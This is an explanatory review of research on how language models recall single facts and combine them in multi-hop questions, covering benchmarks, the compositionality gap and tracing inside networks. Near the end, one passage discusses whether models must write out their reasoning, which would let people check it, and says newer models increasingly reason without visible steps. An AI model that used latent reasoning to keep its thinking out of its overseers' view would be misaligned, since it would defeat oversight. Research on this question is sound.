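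Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of 5 points. Among the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21.3 points. About 35% of all the rare facts were therefore encoded but not directly recalled, and 5.5% were not encoded. So if Gemini 3 Pro cannot give the birth year of an obscure director, the odds are about six to one that it encoded the year, provided the director is no more obscure than the subjects of these pages. A small model like Gemma 3 4B encoded only 43% of all the facts, so when it cannot answer, it is much more likely that it never encoded the fact.

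### What thinking recovers

In the seven models trained to think before answering, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model encoded but could not recall directly. It recovered far fewer of the facts that the model did not encode. Calderon and colleagues variously report this second figure as 5–15%, 5–20% and "less than 20%". The last is the safest, because the profile shares in their main results imply about 4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19% for GPT-5-mini. The estimates for the strongest models are based on very few facts. Gemini 3 Pro failed to encode about 40, and thinking recovered about six of them.

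Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2.

The contrast between encoded and non-encoded facts suggests that thinking mostly retrieves what is stored. The same contrast could arise if thinking worked by inference, because a model that lacks a fact often lacks the neighbouring facts it would need to infer it. For example, a model might reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club known for new bands, and so name the right venue without having stored it. Calderon and colleagues prefer the retrieval account because their questions are single-hop and need no deduction. That account also fits their finding that, with thinking on, these seven models, apart perhaps from Gemini 2.5 Flash,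 gave the right answer more consistently over eight tries. This wouldn't happen if thinking only made their guesses more varied. Chain-of-thought prompting did make the larger Gemma models' answers more varied, and they were right at least once more often but right every time less often.

### Extra computation and related facts

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Thinking to Recall*. They compared the same models with thinking switched on and off, which kept the weights the same, and drew up to 100 answers to each question. With thinking on, models gave correct answers that they almost never gave with it off, even over many attempts. The gain was no larger on questions labelled as multi-step or as requiring reasoning, but there were only about a hundred of these, so the estimates for them are imprecise.

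If thinking improves the recall of a single fact by this much, part of the gain from a chain of thought on two-hop questions may come from better recall of each fact, though the gain is often taken to mean that the model had trouble joining the facts.

Their detailed experiments, all on Gemini 2.5 Flash, support two mechanisms. One is extra computation. A model runs its whole network once for every token it writes, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, a set of 1,000 hard factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on 1,000 simpler questions from EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the benefit came from length and not just from being in thinking mode.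 On SimpleQA-Verified, the gains grew up to about 2,000 tokens of filler and then shrank, and they never matched those from real thinking.

The rest of the gain comes from related facts in the model's thinking, which prime it to recall the answer. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed any that repeated the question or stated the answer, and gave the remainder to the same model with thinking off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, without thinking, it named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With a list of the earlier kings in the prompt, it correctly named Birendra.

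### When the false fact is the bridge

A model that primes itself can also do so with false facts. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check every fact in 100 samples of thinking per question. On SimpleQA-Verified, the final answer was right in 41.4% of the samples whose facts were all true and in 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

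Hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, which explains some of this. To control for difficulty, they compared samples of the same question with and without a false fact, using only questions with at least ten samples of each. They plotted each question's accuracy with a false fact against its accuracy without one and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.86 on EntityQuestions, where a slope of 1 through the origin would mean that false facts made no difference. The remaining effect looks much smaller than in the pooled figures. It may be smaller still, because chance variation in the accuracy without a false fact also flattens the fitted line, and that variation is large with as few as ten samples.

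These averages are a poor guide to the effect of a false bridge. The questions are mostly single-hop, so the false facts are mostly side remarks, and many do no harm. A model that wrongly dates *Jaws* to 1977 can still give Spielberg's birth year. But a model that names George Lucas as the director will give Lucas's birth year, 1944, so the final answer is wrong even though the second hop is accurate. The answer is right only if the wrong director shares Spielberg's birth year, as David Lynch does, or if the model reaches 1946 by a shortcut that ignores the bridge it has just written. In the formula, the chance of a correct answer after a false bridge is roughly g, the chance of a lucky guess. A false bridge should therefore have a far larger effect on a two-hop question than the average effect that Gekhman and colleagues measured, though they did not test chains.

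If a system could keep only the samples that contain at least one fact and no false ones, expected accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified would rise slightly, from 27.9% to 31.3%. A deployed system would need a search engine to check the facts, and could use it to look up the answer instead.

### Asking the false step again

Once a reasoner has written a false step, an experimenter can ask about that step alone. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, did this with two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Thinking. They took 2,500 questions and had a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, compare each answer with a reference solution. If the answer was wrong, the larger model found the earliest sentence that led the reasoning astray and assigned one of three error types:

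- Context conflict: the sentence contradicts the question or an earlier step.
- Knowledge gap: the sentence is false in itself, and the small model fails again when it gets the same point as a standalone question.
- Context-sensitive factual error: the sentence is false in itself, but the small model answers the standalone question correctly.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct answered 66.3% of the questions correctly. Context-sensitive errors made up 22.8% of all samples (about two-thirds of the errors), context conflicts 7.1%, and knowledge gaps 3.8% (11% of the errors). With a different judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the context-sensitive share of errors fell to 59% and the knowledge-gap share was 12%, so the ranking stayed the same but the exact proportions depend on the judge.

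If a model wrote "George Lucas directed *Jaws*" while answering the *Jaws* question, it would then be asked separately, "Who directed *Jaws*?" If it answered Spielberg, the original error would count as context-sensitive. If it answered Lucas again, the error would count as a knowledge gap, even if the model could complete the sentence stating the fact in Wikipedia's article on the film. Calderon and colleagues would call this last case a recall failure. The "knowledge gap" label therefore covers both absent and unrecalled facts, so the small share of errors in this category, if anything, overestimates how often the fact is truly absent.

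But the experiment uses mathematical questions, which have little to do with facts like birth years. The instructions to the judge give 7 × 8 = 54 and a wrong rule for expanding (a + b)² as examples of factual errors. In one of the published cases, the model listed the proper divisors of 220 correctly but added them up to 304 instead of 284. This was an arithmetic slip rather than a forgotten fact, and a fresh attempt at a shorter problem may well succeed. A model cannot recompute Spielberg's birth year, so the two-thirds figure is not a reliable guide to questions about people and films.

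### Asking for both facts separately

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests something closer to factual recall. Each of its 2,925 questions describes a scientist and ends with a detail that rules out one of two similar candidates. One describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a Foreign Member of the Royal Society but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Edward Witten and Albert Einstein, and the answer is Witten. In separate conversations, the model also answers yes/no questions about whether Einstein won the prize and whether Witten did.

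The table gives percentages. The second column is the share of all questions on which the model answered both probes correctly. The last three columns divide up the questions it got wrong.

| Model and thinking setting | Questions wrong | Both probes right, all questions | Errors: both probes right | Errors: one right | Errors: neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9 | 76.3 | 60.7 | 38.1 | 1.3 |
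| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2 | 86.3 | 36.3 | 58.8 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, off | 37.2 | 59.5 | 55.1 | 43.0 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, on | 10.6 | 79.3 | 45.3 | 49.2 | 5.5 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8 | 85.5 | 57.6 | 39.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 44.3 | 2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5 | 97.1 | 78.1 | 21.9 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.1 | 97.7 | 80.4 | 19.6 | 0.0 |

In 36% to 80% of the errors, the model had answered both probes correctly. Hu, Tong and colleagues interpret this as a failure to use available facts, and attribute no more than 5.5% of errors to complete ignorance.

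The 5.5% underestimates ignorance. The correct answer is always yes to one probe and no to the other, so a model that says "no" whenever it is unsure gets exactly one right. To miss both, it must have the facts about two people backwards. Most ignorance should therefore appear under "one right", which holds 20% to 59% of the errors. Not all of those errors come from ignorance, since some models answer one probe correctly because they know that fact. Still, missing facts could explain many more errors than the 5.5% suggests.

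The 80% figure also needs careful interpretation. Gemini 3.1 Pro got both probes right on nearly 98% of all questions, so most of its errors were bound to be on those questions. In every row, questions with both probes right make up a smaller share of errors than of all questions, so a model is more likely to err when it misses a probe. For Claude with high thinking, the error rate was 2.6% with both probes right and 28.9% otherwise.

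When Hu, Tong and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight settings had no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%. So the models can compare two candidates when given the facts. That leaves two explanations when a model answers both probes correctly but gets the main question wrong. It may have recalled both facts and failed to combine them, or it may have failed to recall a fact for the longer question that it could recall for a direct one. The probes can't distinguish between these explanations because they test what a model can recall when asked directly, not what it recalled while answering the main question.

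### What a right or wrong probe proves

A model may answer a standalone question correctly by luck. If it knows neither fact and answers the two yes/no probes by coin flip, it should get both right about as often as both wrong, a quarter of the time each. Claude with low thinking had 9 errors with both probes wrong and 424 with both right, so coin flips on both probes can account for only about 9 of the 424. Guesses based on reputation are right more often than coin flips, however. For example, a model could guess that Einstein won a Nobel Prize because he was a famous physicist.

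Open questions are harder to answer correctly by guessing, and Calderon and colleagues ask each one eight times. Repetition removes random luck but not a consistent guess that happens to be right. For example, a model that always gives 1946 as the birth year of American directors of a certain generation would be right about Spielberg all eight times.

A failed probe is even less conclusive. Xia and colleagues counted a word as a failure only if a model missed it in all 21 attempts. But a model that would produce a word on one attempt in ten still misses it in 20 straight attempts 12% of the time. Another 20 attempts recovered 11.2% of the failed English words. Also giving the word's first letter raised the recovery rate by 50.3 percentage points, while a wrong letter lowered it. Qwen2.5-72B missed "unilateralism" in all 21 attempts, then produced it in 20 of 20 when given the letter u. However,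 Xia and colleagues could not rule out that the model was building a fitting word from the letter and the definition.

Calderon and colleagues' encoding test has the same limit. It requires a correct answer on more than half of eight tries, so a fact that a model gives on one try in five will almost never pass. The test counts that fact as not encoded, although the model has some trace of it. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning can make such rare answers reliable without teaching the model anything new. Because this training rewards the model for its own correct answers, it works only if the model sometimes produces the answer already.

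Wording seems to matter less than one might expect. Calderon and colleagues compared formal and conversational phrasings in 104 tests and found no significant difference. All the questions were clear and complete, and results on the same questions showed that the direction of the question and the surrounding text matter a great deal. A model that fails a question asked in one direction without context might still answer correctly in the other direction, or when given the article.

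Testing on popular facts makes every model look better informed. Calderon and colleagues chose facts that models were likely to have encoded, so that even small models would pass some of the tests. Their rare facts come from little-read Wikipedia pages, but even these are better documented than most of what people ask about at work, such as a company's contracts or a patient's history. Hu, Tong and colleagues also drew on Wikipedia and favoured scientists with detailed profiles. In all eight settings, models made fewer errors when one of the candidates was among the most famous 1%. The 95% to 98% figure therefore describes facts found on Wikipedia. The share that a model never learned must be higher for less documented facts, but nobody has measured it in this way.

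These designs can show that a fact is present in a model, but they cannot prove that it is absent. Its presence becomes less likely as more ways of asking fail. Absence is certain only when the training data could not have contained the fact, as with the people and companies that Glockner and colleagues invented. For real facts, the practical substitute is Calderon and colleagues' encoding test. If a model cannot finish a sentence from its own training text, with thinking off and the whole lead-in supplied, it is unlikely to recall the fact in the middle of a two-hop question.

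## Why two known facts often fail to combine

The compositionality gap, which measures how often a model fails to join two facts it can recall separately, is a conditional probability. If H1 and H2 stand for right answers to the two separate hops, and C for a right answer to the combined question, the gap is

P(not C | H1 and H2)

Suppose a model answers 100 questions like the *Jaws* one, first whole and then as two separate hops.

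| | Combined question right | Combined question wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hops right | 39 | 21 | 60 |
| At least one hop wrong | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| All questions | 43 | 57 | 100 |

The model fails 21 of the 60 questions for which it knows both facts, a gap of 35%. Including the other 40 questions, where it missed at least one fact, would raise the figure to 57/100, or 57%, and wrongly attribute 36 more errors to poor joining.

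The mistaken figure also improves when the model only learns more facts. If it learns the missing facts for 20 of those 40 questions but combines facts no better than before, 80 questions qualify and it gets 28 of them wrong, so the gap is still 35%. But errors over all 100 questions fall from 57 to 46, which looks like better reasoning.

Lucky guesses can distort even the correct calculation. If the model guesses a hop correctly, the question is wrongly counted among the 60 where it knows both facts. The model will probably get the combined question wrong, which inflates the gap. Lucky guesses on combined questions shrink the gap. In the example, the model correctly answered 4 of the 40 questions where it missed a hop. If it also guesses right 10% of the time when it fails to join two known facts, it joined them on about 61% of the 60 questions, and the gap is 39%.

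### From GPT-3 to reasoning models

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed multi-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts even when they could answer each sub-question. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, still had this problem.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) repeated the test on newer models and 18 kinds of task. One task goes from a film to its director to the director's birth year, as in the *Jaws* question. Others involve arithmetic or word games, such as finding a word's antonym and translating that antonym into Spanish. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new item, which the model had to answer immediately.

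Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters failed 20% to 100% of the combinations whose individual hops it could solve, depending on the task. It was not most successful at combining hops on the tasks where it solved the most of them.

Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

| Comparison | Gap of the first model (%) | Gap of the second model (%) |
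|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72 | 39 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74 | 49 |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which thinks before answering | 49 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which thinks before answering | 41 | 31 |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap was no smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama with 405 billion parameters than for the one with 70 billion. Thinking helped o4-mini a great deal, although o4-mini may also differ from GPT-4o in other ways that OpenAI has not published. Only two of the four tasks chain stored facts (the capital of the country a park is in, and the birth year of a book's author), so these figures are a rough guide to questions like the *Jaws* one.

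Khandelwal and Pavlick also looked for signs of the bridge inside the 3-billion-parameter Llama. On the antonym task, the antonym nearly always appeared before its translation. On the film task, the director almost never appeared, even when the model gave the right birth year, so the model apparently went straight from film to year. This direct route was most common on tasks where roughly the same shift in the model's internal coordinates leads from any input to its answer. Whether the bridge appeared had little to do with accuracy.

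The model may have used a bridge even when the method didn't detect one, since the method can detect only one form in which a network might represent a name. However, a second method gave similar results.

### Shortcuts and how to exclude them

A test that counts right answers reached by shortcuts overstates how well a model combines facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick's data contain examples of three kinds of shortcut.

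The first item in a question and its answer may often appear together in the training text. For example, a question might ask for the capital of the country that contains the Taq-i Kisra, an ancient ruin in Iraq. The ruin is close to Baghdad, so many texts about it mention the city, and a model can answer "Baghdad" without first identifying the country as Iraq.

The question may also reveal the bridge. For example, "Where is the maker of the Toyota Alphard headquartered?" contains the maker's name. It also contains the answer, because Toyota is based in the city of Toyota.

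Finally, the last relation alone may favour one answer. If many parks in a dataset are American, a model that replies "Washington, D.C." to every question about the capital of a park's country will often be right.

A stricter benchmark leaves out questions whose first item and answer might have appeared together in training, whose bridge is easy to guess, or whose last relation points to a likely answer. The first filter can only be approximate, because outsiders cannot search the training data of closed models.

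With the shortcuts removed, the results depended heavily on the type of bridge. Without writing any steps, the best models answered 80% of the questions whose hops they knew when the bridge was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. An example with a year as the bridge is "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Steven Spielberg was born?" A model may know that Spielberg was born in 1946 and that Hermann Hesse won the 1946 prize, and still be unable to combine the two facts without writing out the steps.

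### Facts that a model has never used as a second step

Experiments on small models suggest a reason. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had attributes such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The researchers wrote all the training text, so they knew which facts had appeared together.

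One study divided the people in its training text into two groups. The text could include two-hop statements about the first group, such as the birthday of someone's friend, but only single facts about the second. The study then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about three-quarters of the first group and tested them on questions about everyone else.

Models whose original training included no two-hop statements answered about 97% of one-hop questions correctly but about 1% of two-hop questions. Karmim and colleagues tried nine ways of adding to the training text. The best raised two-hop accuracy to 76% on the quarter of the first group held out of fine-tuning. On the second group, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with all nine methods, although the models knew most of the single facts.

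Statements that named the bridge ("her friend is Thierry, who was born in…") did not help on their own, and accuracy stayed at 2%. The models learned to skip the bridge only from statements that skipped it. Practice on two-hop questions did not help with three-hop questions, where accuracy never rose above 2%.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a person must appear in a model's two-hop training text before the model can combine facts about that person. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, narrowed this requirement to the second hop. They trained an eight-layer network on facts that used made-up symbols instead of names. Every fact appeared on its own in training, but only some also appeared in two-hop examples. They then tested new combinations of facts from both groups.

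| First hop | Second hop | Result after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | Perfect accuracy |
| Unpractised | Practised | Clear improvement, but later |
| Practised | Unpractised | Near chance |
| Unpractised | Unpractised | Near chance |

This is consistent with the biographies, where friends and enemies always came from the same group. The model had therefore not practised the second hop of any two-hop question about the second group.

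When a model learns a fact in isolation, it learns to produce an answer from a written name. A two-hop question doesn't name the bridge entity. The model represents that entity only as a pattern of activations formed partway through the network, and the later layers have not learned to retrieve facts from such a pattern unless the model was trained on two-hop examples. A model that has seen Spielberg's birth year only after his name may therefore be unable to use it when asked for the birth year of "the director of *Jaws*".

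Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the later layers extra practice on the internal patterns for the unpractised facts, with no two-hop examples. Accuracy on the failing combinations rose substantially. They also tried a looped network, which passes the signal through the same layers twice. The layers that handle written names on the first pass can then handle the pattern for the bridge on the second, and all four combinations worked.

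The same idea may explain why countries make better bridges than years. Phrases like "the French president", which use a country as an unnamed middle step, are common, but text rarely uses a year this way. No experiment has tested this explanation on large models, and Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that appear together by chance in ordinary text can replace deliberate practice. If they can, models should have the most trouble combining facts about obscure people, because fewer texts mention them.

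Longer chains are even harder. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chains of two, three and four hops. The models could learn all three, but the training data they needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly.

Small models can struggle to combine two facts even when the prompt contains both, so missing practice is not the only cause. *Physics of Language Models* describes a test that first gives three people's birth years. For three more people, it names only someone from the first group who shares their birth year. It then asks when a person in the second group was born. Guessing among the three years gives 33.3%. Models with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training did not reliably beat that, though they answered at least 99.1% of the one-hop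 versions correctly. The 8-billion-parameter Transformers, the standard design, reached about 50% when the prompt contained no unrelated text.

### Why it helps to write the bridge down

Once a model has written "Steven Spielberg", the network processes the name from its first layer, like any other text. The second hop becomes the question "When was Steven Spielberg born?", which the model was trained to answer. The mismatch that Zhang and colleagues found disappears, and the second lookup can use every layer of the network.

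Like a hint that names the bridge, thinking helps only if the model has the second fact. In the example with 100 questions, if the model always joined the facts it knew, it would correct the 21 errors in the top row and raise accuracy from 43% to 64%. The 36 errors in the second row would remain, except where thinking also helped the model recall a missing fact.

When Claude 3.5 Sonnet used a chain of thought on the shortcut-free benchmark, it had the wrong bridge in 96.0% of the questions it failed. When it had the right bridge, it seldom got the second hop wrong. Written chains therefore fail mostly at the first hop, even when the model can answer that hop as a separate question.

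### Questions that run through a number

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. A 2026 test gave frontier models questions that combine facts they already know, with a number as the link between hops. For example, a question might ask who won the Nobel Prize in Physics in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of sodium. Sodium's atomic number is 11, so the answer is Wilhelm Wien, who won in 1911. Other questions start from the age at which a famous person died, or use a number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the union and then ask for its flower or motto.

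Using numbers makes shortcuts unlikely, because hardly any text connects sodium with Wien. For each type of question, the most common answer was right less than 5% of the time. The test also excludes steps that amount to a single fact, such as "the 17th US president", which a model can treat almost as another name for Andrew Johnson.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly, and 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason first. Therefore, when it answers without reasoning, almost all of its errors come from failing to combine facts it knows.

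The test measured latent reasoning by requiring an immediate answer. The table shows accuracy with and without filler, which consisted of the numbers from 1 to 300 placed after the question.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

The filler gives the model extra computation but no information, like the repeated "Let me think." that Gekhman and colleagues used. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. The choice of facts also mattered. On a subset with better-known facts, Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two-hop questions, though Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

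GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 9.7% on two-hop questions and 3.9% on three-hop questions. Progress was uneven, as the older Opus 4 scored higher than Opus 4.5. No model did much better than chance on four-hop questions.

Users cannot switch off Gemini's thinking, so the tester steered it to answer immediately, limited replies to 20 tokens and counted any reply with visible thinking as wrong. Hidden thinking could still have raised Gemini's scores, but the tester put the chance that it raised them significantly at a little under 10%.

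These scores cover all the questions, including any with a hop the model did not know, so they do not directly measure the gap. If Gemini 3 Pro mostly fails questions with an unknown hop, its two-hop gap is somewhat below 40%.

### GPT-6 Astra and the older claims

Newer models have gone further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 questions and put them to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models had to answer on their first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens on any of the 540 samples from each model.

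One question has four versions, which start at different points in the same chain of facts. The longest version starts with the city where Albert Einstein was born, then moves to the longest river there, the national capital farthest downstream on that river, and the inventor that capital's airport is named after. The answer is the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in the inventor's surname. Each shorter version supplies more of the intermediate answers.

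| Where the question starts | Astra | Sol | Samples per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The birth city of Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |

Replacing "the birth city of Albert Einstein" with "Ulm" tripled Astra's accuracy, though a model of this size can surely state where Einstein was born. The hint removes a step that the model could complete in isolation but not along with the others. In the formula for the value of a hint, b therefore depends on the whole question and can be low even for a famous fact. The increase from 62% to 70%, however, is well within chance for 50 samples.

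Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five hops, including some that need fairly rare facts, while Sol can manage two or three. The sample is small, and one person chose all 24 questions. But the questions were new, so Astra is unlikely to have seen them in training, and it did at least as well as Sol on every one.

Subramani suspects the difference comes from Astra's design, a looped transformer that uses layers more than once. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' result, because a second pass gives the network another chance to look up a fact. OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping, and no published experiment separates the two explanations.

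Other tests without written reasoning also show that the ability is growing. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff et al., 2026) tested models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 on 43 benchmarks and estimated how long a person needs for the tasks that a model gets right half the time. That time has doubled about once a year since 2019, reaching about three minutes for GPT-5.5. But most of these tasks have little to do with recalling facts.

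*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.5 63% on one of its benchmarks, a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops. A perfect score on a lookup task doesn't show that Astra could recall ten facts in a row from memory.

These results supersede the strongest of the older claims. In the first version of their paper, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported that Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed completely at latent two-hop questions about invented facts unless the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt. Both models could answer when they used a chain of thought. The later version by Balesni and colleagues explains that if models generally failed in this way, they would have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks, and people could check it.

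That conclusion no longer holds for frontier models and well-known facts, but it may still hold for facts that a model learns late, from a few separate documents. Balesni and colleagues taught their invented facts by fine-tuning, and facts learned this way seem much harder to combine than facts learned during the original training. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own records could therefore find that the model answers questions about each record correctly but cannot link two records without writing out the steps.

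## How the network passes the bridge from one lookup to the next

Accuracy scores can show that a model fails to combine two facts it can recall separately, but not where the process fails. The model may never identify the bridge, may identify it too late, or may represent it in a form that the next lookup cannot use. Researchers tell these cases apart by tracing the bridge through the network.

### Layers, hidden states and patching

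Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers and passes all the lists through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 3 8B and 80 in Llama 3 70B. Every layer changes the numbers a little. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

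Each layer has two main parts. Attention moves information only from earlier tokens to later ones. The feed-forward part works on each token separately. Earlier research suggests that it holds most of the stored facts, and that each fact is concentrated in a few neighbouring layers.

In the prompt "The birth year of the director of *Jaws* is", no token before *Jaws* can represent Spielberg, because information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. The model has to produce the answer at "is", the last token. The bridge, Spielberg, therefore has to form at *Jaws* or later and reach the last token with enough layers left to look up his birth year.

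Patching tests what a hidden state contributes. An experimenter saves a hidden state from one prompt, then runs a second prompt and overwrites the hidden state at a chosen token and layer with the saved one. Suppose the second prompt asks when the director of the first *Star Wars* film was born, and the model answers 1944, George Lucas's birth year. If pasting in a state saved from a prompt about *Jaws* changes the answer to 1946, Steven Spielberg's birth year, that state identified Spielberg, or at least carried his birth year, and the later layers used it. If the answer doesn't change, the state may have carried nothing relevant, or it may have been pasted in after the lookup had finished.

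### An early bridge and a late answer

In 2024, Yang and colleagues looked for both steps in Meta's LLaMA-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Their dataset, TwoHopFact, has 45,595 two-hop prompts, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they swapped in a different song, "Thriller", and compared the hidden states at the end of the two descriptions. To estimate how strongly each state pointed to Wonder, they treated it as if it came from the last layer and measured the probability of the first token of his name. At the best layer, the original description gave the bridge a higher probability than the swapped one in 71% of prompts for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

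For the second hop, they nudged the hidden state in the direction that strengthens Wonder's name and checked whether the model's prediction moved closer to its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in 64%, 65% and 61% of cases, from the smallest model to the largest, so only the first hop improved with size. These percentages count any change in the right direction, however small, and each comes from the best of dozens of layers. The evidence for a second step is therefore weak on average, but it is much stronger for some kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given anthem, both tests succeeded more than 80% of the time at every size. The bridge in those prompts is a country, the type of bridge that later models also handle best.

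*Hopping Too Late* located the two steps more precisely, in six open models of about 7 to 70 billion parameters. It used Patchscopes, which pastes a hidden state into a separate prompt that lists a few entities with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model continues the prompt with "John Lennon", the state counts as containing John Lennon. On questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared at the end of the first item at layer 9 on average, and the answer appeared at the last token at about layer 13 or 14.

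This order suggests how a model could store both facts and still fail to answer the question. Suppose Spielberg's birth year is stored mainly around layer 8, but the model doesn't identify him as the bridge until layer 12. By then, the signal has passed the layers that hold his birth year, and it cannot go back. If the prompt names Spielberg, the signal carries his name from the first layer, so the model can look up his birth year at layer 8.

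Back-patching tests this by copying a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token and running the rest of the network again, so the signal passes through some of the same layers twice. Depending on the model and the token, it produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong although it could answer both hops separately.

Those figures are an upper limit, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs, and nobody knew in advance which one to use. If questions fail because the bridge appears too late, it should appear later in failed questions than in successful ones. It did in four of the six models, by three layers in Llama 3 8B but by only 0.2 of a layer in LLaMA 2 7B. In the other two, it appeared slightly earlier.

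### An answer that appears before the bridge

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the step-by-step picture comes from studying only short chains. They applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B answered correctly. The table gives the average layer at which each item first appeared in Llama 3 8B, before filtering out noisy output.

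| Hops | First bridge, at the end of the first item | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Three | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Four | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge appeared before the answer, as in *Hopping Too Late*. But on four-hop questions, the answer appeared first, which should not happen if the network works through the chain one hop at a time.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related items at once, at several tokens and in no fixed order, and that attention in later layers picks out the answer. On this view, the wording of the question can bring up candidate answers at the last token, even before the network has identified every bridge. A model fails when the question brings up too little about the later hops or the later layers do not pick out the right item. To test whether the early candidates matter, they replaced hidden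 states with damaged versions. In the weaker GPT-J, damage to the early layers at the last few tokens lowered the probability of the right answer more than damage at the first item. In Llama 3 8B, damage at the last tokens had much less effect.

However, an early answer doesn't necessarily mean that the network skipped the chain. If a four-hop question ends by asking for a continent, "Europe" is a likely candidate at the last token whatever the earlier hops are. If Europe is correct, that guess looks like an early answer. The inversion on four-hop questions remained in Llama 3 8B after the researchers applied their filters, but a filter for noisy output may not remove a sensible guess. The two accounts predict the same order for two-hop questions, so they disagree mostly about longer chains.

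### Why a fact learned alone fails as a second step

Experiments on small networks can go further because researchers control the training data. Zhang and colleagues taught their eight-layer transformer 40,000 single facts but drew its two-hop examples from only 95% of them. The network learned every fact, but it could combine a new pair of facts only if the second had been a second hop in training.

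The researchers first checked whether the first lookup produced a usable bridge. At layer 5, the network had a clear representation of the bridge at the token for the first relation. They replaced it with the representation of the same entity from a different fact. Early in training this swap usually made the answer wrong, which means that each representation was tied to its own context. Later the swap began to work, and its success rate rose together with accuracy on new combinations. Eventually it worked even when the replacement came from a fact that had never appeared in a two-hop example. The first lookup therefore produced a usable bridge in every case, so the failure had to come from the second lookup.

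Their explanation is that learning single facts doesn't train the upper layers to do the second lookup, because the lower layers have already found the answer. To apply this to the *Jaws* example, suppose the training text contains "Steven Spielberg" and "birth year". The lower layers find 1946 from the written name, and by layer 5 the hidden state at "birth year" already represents 1946, so the upper layers only have to convert it into output. A two-hop question instead requires the upper layers to look up the birth year from a hidden state that represents Spielberg.

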